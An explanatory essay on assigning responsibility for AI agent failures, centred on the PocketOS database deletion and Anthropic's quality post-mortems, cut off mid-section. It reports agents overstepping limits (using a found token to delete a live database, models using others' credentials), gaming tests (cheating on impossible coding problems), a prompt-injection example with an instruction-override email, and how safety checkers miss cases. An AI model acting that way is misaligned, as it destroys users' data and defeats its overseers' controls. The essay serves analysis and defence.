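# Who is responsible when an AI agent fails: the model, the orchestration layer or the deployer

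## The parts of an agent and three meanings of responsibility

An AI agent is a software system in which a trained language model picks the next step towards a goal and other software carries it out, repeating until the task ends. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, file paperwork and maintain computer systems. Often one company trains the model, another writes the program that runs it, a third rents out the servers, and a fourth deploys the finished agent. If the agent then deletes the wrong files or pays the wrong person, all four have contributed to the failure, and each can blame the others.

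### One request, step by step

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The employer is the deployer, the business or person that sets an agent to work, gives it access and benefits from it. The employee's request goes first to the orchestration layer, the software that calls the model in a loop. Engineers often call this software the harness or scaffold. It builds a prompt, which is one long text containing the standing instructions, the employee's request, the history of the task so far and a description of each available tool, such as reading a file or submitting a claim.

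The foundation model takes in that text and produces more text. Part of the output may be a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and fills in its inputs (submit a claim, hotel, $240). Nothing happens outside the model until the orchestration layer acts on that line. The layer reads it, checks it against whatever permission rules its developers wrote, and either runs it or refuses. Anthropic's sample rules are to flag anything over $100 and never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation.

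Running the call requires a credential, a password or digital token that the expense system uses to check that the sender is allowed to make the request. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post, describes an early design in which code written by the model ran in the same software container as the credentials. An attacker who tricked the model into reading its environment could steal the credentials. The engineers moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault, and a separate program now fetches them and makes the call. This prevents an attacker from stealing the tokens, but the agent can still make a harmful call that they permit.

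The request then reaches a host, the cloud company that runs the system on which the agent acts. That system checks the credential and then accepts the claim or, in Anthropic's example, reports that a hotel charge is over the nightly cap. It often cannot detect that an agent sent the request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The developers of only seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six of the agents looked much like an ordinary Chrome browser.

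The orchestration layer adds the host's answer to the history and calls the model again. This time the output may be a request for the employee's permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, describes the same cycle and identifies two settings in the orchestration layer. One is a limit on the number of turns, without which an agent can loop until the budget runs out. The other is whether the software saves the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results, without which nobody can later reconstruct what the agent did.

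Because the prompt contains both instructions and material to work on, an attacker can disguise one as the other. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a document, web page or message that the agent will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching an inbox reads an email that tells it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model produces the tool call to forward them, and if no rule in the orchestration layer stops it, the messages are sent under the user's own credential. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors live traffic and has outside testers attack its systems, but it warns that even together these measures don't guarantee protection. It also asks customers to choose carefully which tools, data and permissions they give the agent, so the developer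 and deployer share responsibility for the defence.

### Who owns which part

Anthropic's April 2026 post divides an agent into four layers. The model supplies the intelligence. The harness holds the model's instructions and guardrails. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or the expense software. The environment is the product in which the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach, so the same agent carries different stakes on a company laptop and on a private phone. The engineering post uses "harness" a little differently, for the loop that calls Claude and routes its tool calls. "Orchestration layer" covers both senses. The four layers do not include the deployer or the host because the scheme lists components without specifying who owns them.

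Anthropic also argues that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment, though it has an interest in making this point because it sells models. Outside evidence does show that the layers around the model matter, at least for performance. Liu cites WildClawBench, which runs the same long tasks in different harnesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 56.8% inside OpenAI's own Codex. Liu cautions that such figures do not cleanly isolate the effect of the harness, but the eight-point gap is hard to attribute to the model, which was the same in both.

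The parts of an agent often have different owners. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on three families of model: GPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. Only the companies behind those families and Chinese developers ran their own models. Other developers rent the model and supply the orchestration layer, either writing it from scratch or building it with an agent framework, a reusable library such as the open-source LangGraph. The tools belong to whoever sells the email or expense software. The deployer normally issues the credentials and decides what they give access to.

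Companies also combine roles. OpenAI makes both the model and the orchestration layer of ChatGPT Agent, which works in a hosted virtual computer. Anthropic's Managed Agents service supplies the model, the loop and a sandbox for running code, though customers can connect it to their own private cloud. With HubSpot's Breeze, businesses build agents by filling in templates. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the orchestration, and the customer decides what the agent does and whether its actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a joint product of platform and customer, and note that neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed. Assigning responsibility therefore requires knowing which role a company played in the step that failed, as well as which company was involved.

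### Fixed code and a model that works by chance

Most of the software around the model is predictable. Barring timing and network problems, the same version of a library returns the same result for the same input, so an engineer can reproduce a fault, find the faulty line and ship a correction. A foundation model is less predictable because it assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can produce a sensible tool call ninety-nine times and a destructive one the hundredth. Training can make the bad output rarer, but the developer cannot guarantee that it will never occur.

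Small error rates compound over long tasks. Liu calculates that if each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a run of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no error (0.99 to the power of 100), and a run of 500 steps has less than a 1% chance. Liu adds that the decline is faster when errors cluster, but this seems wrong, since clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer runs. Agents also recover from some mistakes, so these figures don't measure the chance that a run succeeds.

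Programmers can limit how much of an agent's behavior depends on chance. In what Liu calls an agentic workflow, the programmer fixes the order of steps and the model only fills in some of them. In a harness-style agent, the model's output also determines the order, within conditions the programmer sets. In either design, hard rules such as a block on claims over a hundred dollars apply whatever the model proposes.

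*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) builds a general argument on that last fact. The paper treats the model as an outside supplier of recommendations and reserves the name "AI agent" for the wrapper around it. The wrapper accepts the model's recommendation, however inappropriate, and activates the tools, so it must protect the user from harm and repair any damage to third parties. The user answers for having used the chain of services at all. The argument is right about where a proposal becomes an act, but weaker on how much the wrapper's developers can foresee. Their hundred-dollar rule stops an absurd claim but lets through a plausible $90 one for a dinner that never took place.

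### Cause, prevention and payment

Someone who asks who was responsible for an agent's failure may be asking which part caused the harm, who could have prevented it most cheaply, or who must legally pay. The three questions can have different answers. In an invented case, the agent pays bills as well as filing receipts, and the model misreads a hotel's $400.00 as $40,000. The orchestration layer has no rule about large sums, the employer's credential permits payments of any size, and the payment system sends the money at once. The hotel closes down before anyone asks for the money back.

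The question of cause is about the past, and traces and repeat runs can help answer it. Here the misreading started the failure, but the money would not have moved if any of the other three conditions had been different.

Deciding who should have prevented a harm means comparing costs. Legal economists use the term least-cost avoider for the party that could have averted the harm at the lowest expense. The model developer might spend heavily on training and still leave some misreadings. The orchestration layer's developer could have added a limit in an afternoon, and the employer could perhaps have capped the credential in a minute. Placing losses on the least-cost avoider is meant to prevent future harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* says legal economists treat liability as an incentive that keeps harm from exceeding its optimal level. But the cheapest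 precaution is much easier to identify after a failure. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use its customers will find for an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Cloud companies try to settle such duties in advance with a shared-responsibility model, a table that assigns each security task to the provider or the customer.

Who pays for a loss depends on law and contract. A contract can leave the loss with a party that neither caused it nor could have prevented it cheaply. Under joint and several liability, an injured person may claim the full damages from any one of the liable parties.

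### The but-for test

Courts in the English-speaking world usually approach causation with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without a given factor. Justice Gorsuch (2020), writing for the United States Supreme Court in the job discrimination case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, described the method as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Often several factors pass the test. In Gorsuch's example, two cars collide after one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, and each lapse may be a but-for cause. In the hotel case, the misreading, the missing rule, the unlimited credential and the instant payment all pass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where several factors were each necessary for a harm, the law of torts (civil wrongs) commonly holds each wrongdoer liable in full, so blaming the others would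 not necessarily help any of the four parties.

The but-for test alone counts too many things as causes. For example, the employee's decision to travel is also a but-for cause of the lost $40,000. Courts therefore require proximate cause as well, which has no precise definition. The usual formulas exclude harm that was too remote, coincidental or unforeseeable, and scholars disagree about whether these judgments are findings of fact or policy choices.

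The test also misses some causes. Suppose two agents each email the same secret file to the same stranger. If either email had not been sent, the other would still have leaked the secret, so neither is a but-for cause. Courts hold culpable parties liable in such cases anyway. When a foundation model is involved, testing whether a change affects the outcome also takes many runs, because the result of a single rerun may differ by chance.

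### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure that can handle the two emails. Roughly, they count a factor as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some set of other changes to the facts. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of such changes needed. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

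Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. If five of the other votes switched, the count would be 6–5, and any remaining supporter could change the result. So k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the actual count is 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters scores 1. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

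| Case | Other changes needed (k) | Score of each cause | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Election won 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Two emails, either one enough to leak the file | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hotel payment, all four conditions necessary | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The last column shows that the scores are not shares of a total. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) models a fire in wet wood that needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match. If each is 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, the fire equals the smaller of the two numbers, so changing either to 0 prevents the fire. Each therefore scores 1. Every necessary condition of an agent's failure also scores 1, however many there are, so the formula cannot divide the blame among them. Chockler and Halpern wonder whether "degree of criticality" would have been a better name. Weighting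 the factors, which they also suggest, does not help here, because the weighted score is a factor's own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the other changes needed. When no other changes are needed, the score is 1 for any weight.

The degree of blame is a separate measure that takes into account what a person knew before acting. It is the degree of responsibility they would expect to have, on average, given that knowledge. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A lawyer may instead ask the court to consider what someone should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented danger to patients with high blood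 pressure. This is relevant to deployers, who cannot know which run of an agent will go wrong but can often read that some will.

Dividing responsibility into shares that add up to one requires a further rule. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for agents. It defines a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability of the harm in the same run with that party's decisions removed or neutralised. A contribution counts only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The contributions are then scaled so that the shares, plus any remainder assigned to institutions such as standard-setters, total 1. In the hotel case, removing any of the four conditions brings the probability to zero, so the contributions are equal. If everyone could foresee the loss and there is no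 remainder, each party gets a quarter. This even split comes from the scaling and does not measure who was more careless. If the model developer could not have foreseen the loss, its share falls to zero and the other three rise to a third each. Hu and colleagues call causal contribution a "theoretical anchor" that nobody observes directly, and propose approximating it from traces, replays and controlled removal of components.

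## The PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Separate companies supplied the model, the orchestration layer and the hosting. PocketOS's founder and the hosting company both published accounts within days, so the but-for test can be tried on a real failure.

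### What happened

PocketOS was the deployer. Its orchestration layer was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events the day after the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for another credential instead of asking Crane, and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control Railway. The command deleted the volume, or virtual disk,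 that held the live production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months had no account in the restored database, though the payment company still billed them.

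Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported Railway's explanation that a support engineer had thought someone else was already working on the ticket. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Chandler's article of 4 May described PocketOS as still running on the old backup, with large gaps, but also quoted Railway's spokesperson saying the company had restored the data. The lasting harm therefore seems to have been a lost weekend and a great deal of manual work, with little or no permanent data loss.

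The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane, writing on Saturday 25 April, said it had happened the previous afternoon. Some reports put the deletion on 25 April, and the database also carries a news report dated "Friday, April 25, 2026", although that day was a Saturday.

### Crane's account and Railway's

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He pointed out that he had written explicit safety rules into the project and paid for the most expensive model, so nobody could tell him he should have bought a better one. Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems, but they did not stop the deletion. He also listed earlier failures, including a critical bug in Plan Mode that a Cursor employee had acknowledged in December 2025. Plan Mode is meant to limit the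 agent to reading until the user approves a plan, but in that case a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent still ran more commands.

Crane thought Railway's failings were arguably worse, because they were built into the platform and affected every customer. The API deleted a production volume without any confirmation. A token made for managing domains could also destroy data, and Railway had not warned him of this when the token was created. The backups were on the same disk as the original. Meanwhile, Railway was promoting a server that lets AI agents manage its customers' projects. Crane called the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure" and left the model's share of responsibility for a later piece.

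In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab conceded that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, while deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions and now also delays the deletion of backups.

The two accounts conflict on tokens. Crane wrote that customers could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab listed four levels of access: the whole account, one workspace, one project (down to a single environment), and OAuth, through which a user grants chosen permissions to an outside app. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admitted that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much power. Crane seems to have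 been wrong about environments. He may have been right about operations, since the first three levels restrict where a token works and Abdelwahab mentions no restriction on what it can do there. Even a token limited to PocketOS's live project might have been able to delete its disk as well as manage its domains.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane cited Railway's own documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site for every customer. The recovery shows that a usable copy survived somewhere, but it didn't help the rental firms on Saturday, when neither Crane nor Railway's support staff could say whether it existed.

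Railway's statements are also hard to reconcile. Cooper's first reply to Crane was that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab wrote that the API had always carried out requests made with a valid token. If the API's behavior surprised the chief executive, it is hard to blame a customer for not expecting it. Railway's spokesperson told Chandler that the customer's AI "was granted" a token with full permissions, while Abdelwahab agreed with Crane that the agent had found it on the user's machine.

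Neither company's account establishes whether PocketOS's staging and production environments shared the deleted disk. Crane and Railway both call it a production volume, but the agent's later explanation refers to a staging volume whose identifier might have been shared across environments. If a single disk served both, then PocketOS had tied its test system to its live data, and a token limited to staging might not have prevented the deletion.

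Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and neither appears to have made one since. Some press coverage confused the two companies. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, described Cursor as operated by Anthropic, although Cursor was a separate company using Anthropic's model.

Anthropic had, however, described this kind of behavior before the incident. In its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported that the model had sometimes acquired authentication tokens irresponsibly during internal use. Once, when it lacked the login it needed to submit code, it searched for and used a token that it knew belonged to someone else. Another time, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and used it to post a question from its user's account. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.6 was more cautious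 than its predecessor in tests of destructive actions, including the deletion of data volumes. Anthropic could therefore fairly say that the model was an improvement, but not that the agent's search for a token was unforeseeable.

### The case against PocketOS

In a long discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with software engineers, many programmers argued that Crane was mainly at fault and complained that he had blamed everyone but himself. They pointed out that PocketOS had broken two old rules of system administration that have nothing to do with AI. The first is least privilege, which means giving any person or program only the access its job requires. The second is to keep backups in several places, at least one of them away from the original.

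A few commenters defended him. One argued that Cursor had promised guardrails and that customers have to trust vendors at some point, since nobody checks how Amazon makes its storage as durable as it claims. Another thought that a hosting company should warn customers clearly if it issues a key with unlimited permissions.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane describes no such decision, only a token left in a file. The difference is small, because an agent that can read files and run commands can use any credentials in the files it can open. A deployer therefore has to search a machine for credentials before letting an agent work on it.

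Alexey Grigorev took the opposite view to Crane after a similar accident. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with a platform for online courses, and had been using Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Chandler, the agent created duplicate resources by mistake, tried to remove them, and deleted the production database. Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and delegated commands that were his last layer of safety. He left the agent unchanged and added more backups in more places, daily tests of restoring them, and settings that block deletion.

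Grigorev's response was sensible, but it does not prove that only the deployer was at fault. He fixed what he controlled. A customer cannot retrain the model or rewrite the host's API, so a customer's list of repairs will nearly always include only things the customer could have done.

### Removing one factor at a time

The table changes one fact at a time and keeps the others the same. The costs are rough judgments because none of the companies has published figures.

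| Factor | Who controlled it | Change | Likely result | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model guessed that deletion was safe | Anthropic | The model asks Crane first | No deletion | More training, with no guarantee |
| The safety rules were only text in a prompt | Cursor, with rules added by PocketOS | Software outside the model blocks destructive calls | Probably no deletion | Engineering, extra computing, some false alarms |
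| A token lay in a readable file | PocketOS | PocketOS keeps it where the agent cannot read it | No deletion, unless the agent finds another token | Minutes |
| The token had power over the whole account | PocketOS chose it; Railway designed the choice | The token can manage domains and nothing else | Railway refuses the call | Minutes if Railway offers such a token; development work for Railway if not |
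| The API deleted at once | Railway | Railway holds deleted volumes for 48 hours | A short outage, then full recovery | A modest code change and two days of storage |
| No recent backup existed elsewhere | PocketOS | PocketOS copies the database daily to another provider | At most a day of bookings missing | Storage, a scheduled job, occasional restore tests |

Each of the first four changes would have prevented the deletion, and each of the last two would have made it much less harmful. All six factors are therefore but-for causes of the bad weekend, but only the first four are causes of the deletion itself. The degree-of-responsibility formula gives them all the same score because each was necessary. Railway's mix-up over the support ticket also belongs on the list because it prolonged the outage.

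The model's guess easily passes the test, but nobody could have guaranteed that the model wouldn't guess. Anthropic ran a relevant experiment for its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. It took internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview choose the next step from the point just before that act. Each model acted destructively less than half the time. If the PocketOS session resembled those, a second run from the same point would more likely than not have left the database alone. The comparison is loose, because the sessions ran in Anthropic's own software and another AI judged the results. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6, and in a separate simulated test it took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases.

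Better models make such accidents rarer but don't eliminate them. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July 2026, described how the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

A token limited to staging might have made Railway refuse the command, but Crane could not have used it to manage the live site's domains, which was presumably why he wanted a token. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains and nothing else. If Railway did not offer one, the simple precaution was to keep the broad token off the machine. Railway knew what that token could do, and Crane says he would have kept it off the machine had he known too.

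PocketOS has less of an excuse for its backups. Crane complained that the warning was buried in Railway's documentation, but PocketOS could have read it, and a company whose customers cannot trade without its database has good reason to find out where its backups are stored. A copy with another provider would also have protected PocketOS if Railway's own systems had failed or Railway had gone out of business.

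Of the measures in the table, the 48-hour delay still seems to offer the most protection for the least effort. It protects every Railway customer, whether the mistake comes from an agent, a script or an engineer. Railway did not need to foresee anything about AI, since it had already built the delay into its dashboard to protect people from their own mistakes. Extending it to the API took only days. Hacker News commenters noted that Amazon and Google offer comparable protection for databases. A delay inconveniences customers who want data deleted immediately, for instance to honor a privacy request, but a host can handle those cases as exceptions.

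Crane's first demand was for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving a text message. Commenters doubted that any confirmation inside the API would help, because an agent trying to delete the disk would answer yes, or make a second call if the API required one. Approval by a person on a separate channel is a more serious proposal, but an experiment suggests that people are poor at this kind of checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

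Those testers were not protecting their own data, and clicking "approve" takes less thought than typing the name of a live database. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic checker that it sells as part of its product. Even so, the study is a reason to prefer a delay, which works even when nobody is paying attention.

### Why a system prompt cannot enforce a rule

Crane wrote, correctly, that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". The system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, is only part of the text the model reads, so it only changes how likely each output is. No separate mechanism checks the output against those instructions and blocks violations. A token without permission to delete does prevent deletion, because Railway's server checks the token and refuses the call whatever the model has written.

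Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives some idea of how much a prompt can change a model's behavior. Testers gave the model coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly. With minimal instructions, it cheated in 50% of cases. When the prompt asked it to report an unreasonable task instead of working around it, the rate fell to 23%. That is a useful reduction for one paragraph of text, but the failure rate is still far too high for a security control. Prompting also made the model less likely to take too much initiative in coding work. It made no difference when the model used a graphical interface, where Opus 4.6 kept improvising even when the prompt told it not to.

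Software between the model and its tools can provide better protection. A month before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a checker that examines risky tool calls before they run. In one example it is meant to block, which is close to what happened at PocketOS, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The post also describes what it calls honest mistakes, in which an agent assumes a shared resource is a test one. But the checker was part of Claude Code, and PocketOS was running an Anthropic model inside Cursor. A deployer who buys a model through another firm's product does not automatically get the protections that the model's developer has built around it.

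The checker is also a language model, so it makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's tests it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the cases it missed, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In the August study it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that had been shown to the testers. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that this was better than asking people to approve every step, but pointed out that 11% still got through. A checker like this would probably have saved PocketOS's database, but the protection from a narrower token or a delayed deletion would not have depended on a model catching the command.

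Cursor's responsibility is the hardest to judge because neither its logs nor PocketOS's settings are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a guardrail failed or was never on. Crane quoted Cursor's advertised guardrails but did not say which he had switched on. One Hacker News commenter claimed that Crane had elsewhere said the agent was in Plan Mode, which would make Cursor's failure much worse, but Crane's long post does not mention it. Users often loosen such controls. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

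### The agent's written "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent quoted an instruction never to guess and wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It also wrote that it had not checked the volume's identifier or read Railway's documentation, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing", and most of the headlines featured it.

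The model's confession doesn't carry the weight a person's would. People know things about their own motives that others don't, and they rarely admit to something that will hurt them unless it is true. Neither reason applies to the model, which loses nothing by admitting fault. Cursor would have sent it the text of the session with Crane's question at the end, and the model generated a plausible continuation. Its reply is an interpretation of that text, written after the outcome was known and in answer to an angry customer.

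Parts of the confession can be checked. The trace would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, and Crane confirmed that the rules it quoted were consistent with Cursor's published prompt and his own project rules. One of those rules forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", but deleting a Railway volume is not a command in git, a program for tracking versions of code. The confession treats the rule as broken anyway, on the grounds that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule mentions. The quoted wording suggests that this particular rule did not cover the deletion, which is a different fault from a model ignoring a clear prohibition and has a different remedy.

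*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) gives further reason for doubt. It asked language models to explain an agent's actions in 20 cases where the action was demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each produced a fluent justification in 16 of the 20, and Gemini in 19. The samples were small, and these were mostly older models explaining another system's choices. They also defended bad actions, whereas the PocketOS agent condemned its own. In both situations, though, the framing of the question may have shaped the explanation, since the experiment's prompt invited a justification and Crane's question, coming after a disaster, invited an apology.

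In its confession, the agent also attributed the failure to missing knowledge, saying it guessed because it had not checked. That explanation may be wrong even if every statement about what it failed to read is true. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text. It compared what each agent did with estimates of what the agent believed about its surroundings, which came from asking the agent and from examining the model's internal states. Some failures seemed to come from how the agent turned information into action, even though the information was available. The measurements could not identify the cause of any single failure. Still, an agent may have the relevant fact and act against it, and a later statement that it "didn't know" would hide this.

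Anthropic designed its checker to address a similar concern. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary, because the agent might give a persuasive reason why a dangerous command was fine. When the engineers included both the commentary and the tools' results, the checker was worse at catching agents that had overstepped.

Apologies of this kind have also become routine. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes a Claude agent blaming its "own carelessness". *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. If a model writes much the same apology after very different accidents, the apology is poor evidence about the cause of any one of them.

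*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which also treats generated explanations as unreliable, recommends asking controlled questions and varying the input to see how the decision changes. For PocketOS, that would mean restoring the session to the moment of the credential mismatch, replacing the real database with a dummy, and running the session many times each with and without the safety rules. The difference in how often the agent deleted the disk would measure the rules' effect. Crane's post contains the final command and the apology, but not the trace needed for this test.

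## Claude's drops in quality in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's engineers have twice had to find out which part of their own agent had failed, and they had access to nearly everything that outsiders lack in the PocketOS case. In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users complained that Claude had become less capable, and some suspected that the company was secretly serving a cheaper version of the model. Anthropic investigated each time and published a post-mortem. It traced the 2025 problems to the servers that run the model, and the 2026 problems to Claude Code, its coding agent.

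The dates below come from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), its incident log *Model output quality* (2025), and its second post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026).

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Days | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
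| Servers favored absurd words | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August |
| Compiler bug lost the best word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 9 to 18 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Code kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, after an hour's idleness |
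| Prompt limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

### Three server bugs

Customers can buy access to Claude from Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The model runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version that accepted much longer prompts. The error was rare until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change made it far more common. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. One user could get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic gave little explanation of why servers built for long prompts answered ordinary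 ones badly.

The other two bugs affected the last step of producing text, when separate software uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token (a word or piece of a word). One was a configuration mistake on the TPU servers that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and syntax errors in code.

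The compiler bug made the software discard tokens it should have kept. Before picking a token, the software narrows the list to the most probable ones. A large model runs across tens of chips, which makes a full sort slow, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method that should have made errors only among improbable tokens. But the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. In late August they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper error in the approximate method. If the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 95% and the software drops that token, the resulting program is broken even though the model ranked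 the right token first. The bug also depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The effects varied greatly by host. Neither TPU bug reached Bedrock or Vertex AI. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Two deployers using the same model in the same week could therefore have had noticeably different agents. After complaints in 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton had argued, in a statement Willison quoted, that quality could not drift because every server loaded the same frozen file and ran "exactly the same software". In 2025, the chips, compilers and routing differed, though the file may still have been the same everywhere.

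Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some other providers swap the model behind a name without notice. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, could by default serve versions of the same model compressed to different degrees.

The model was therefore not at fault in 2025, but only if "the model" means the trained file alone. A deployer who rents a model gets that file and the servers as a single service and cannot repair either. Users who blamed "the model" were right about which supplier was at fault, though they misidentified the part that failed.

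### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, the way Claude Code called the model changed. The servers worked normally, and developers who called Claude through Anthropic's API saw no change.

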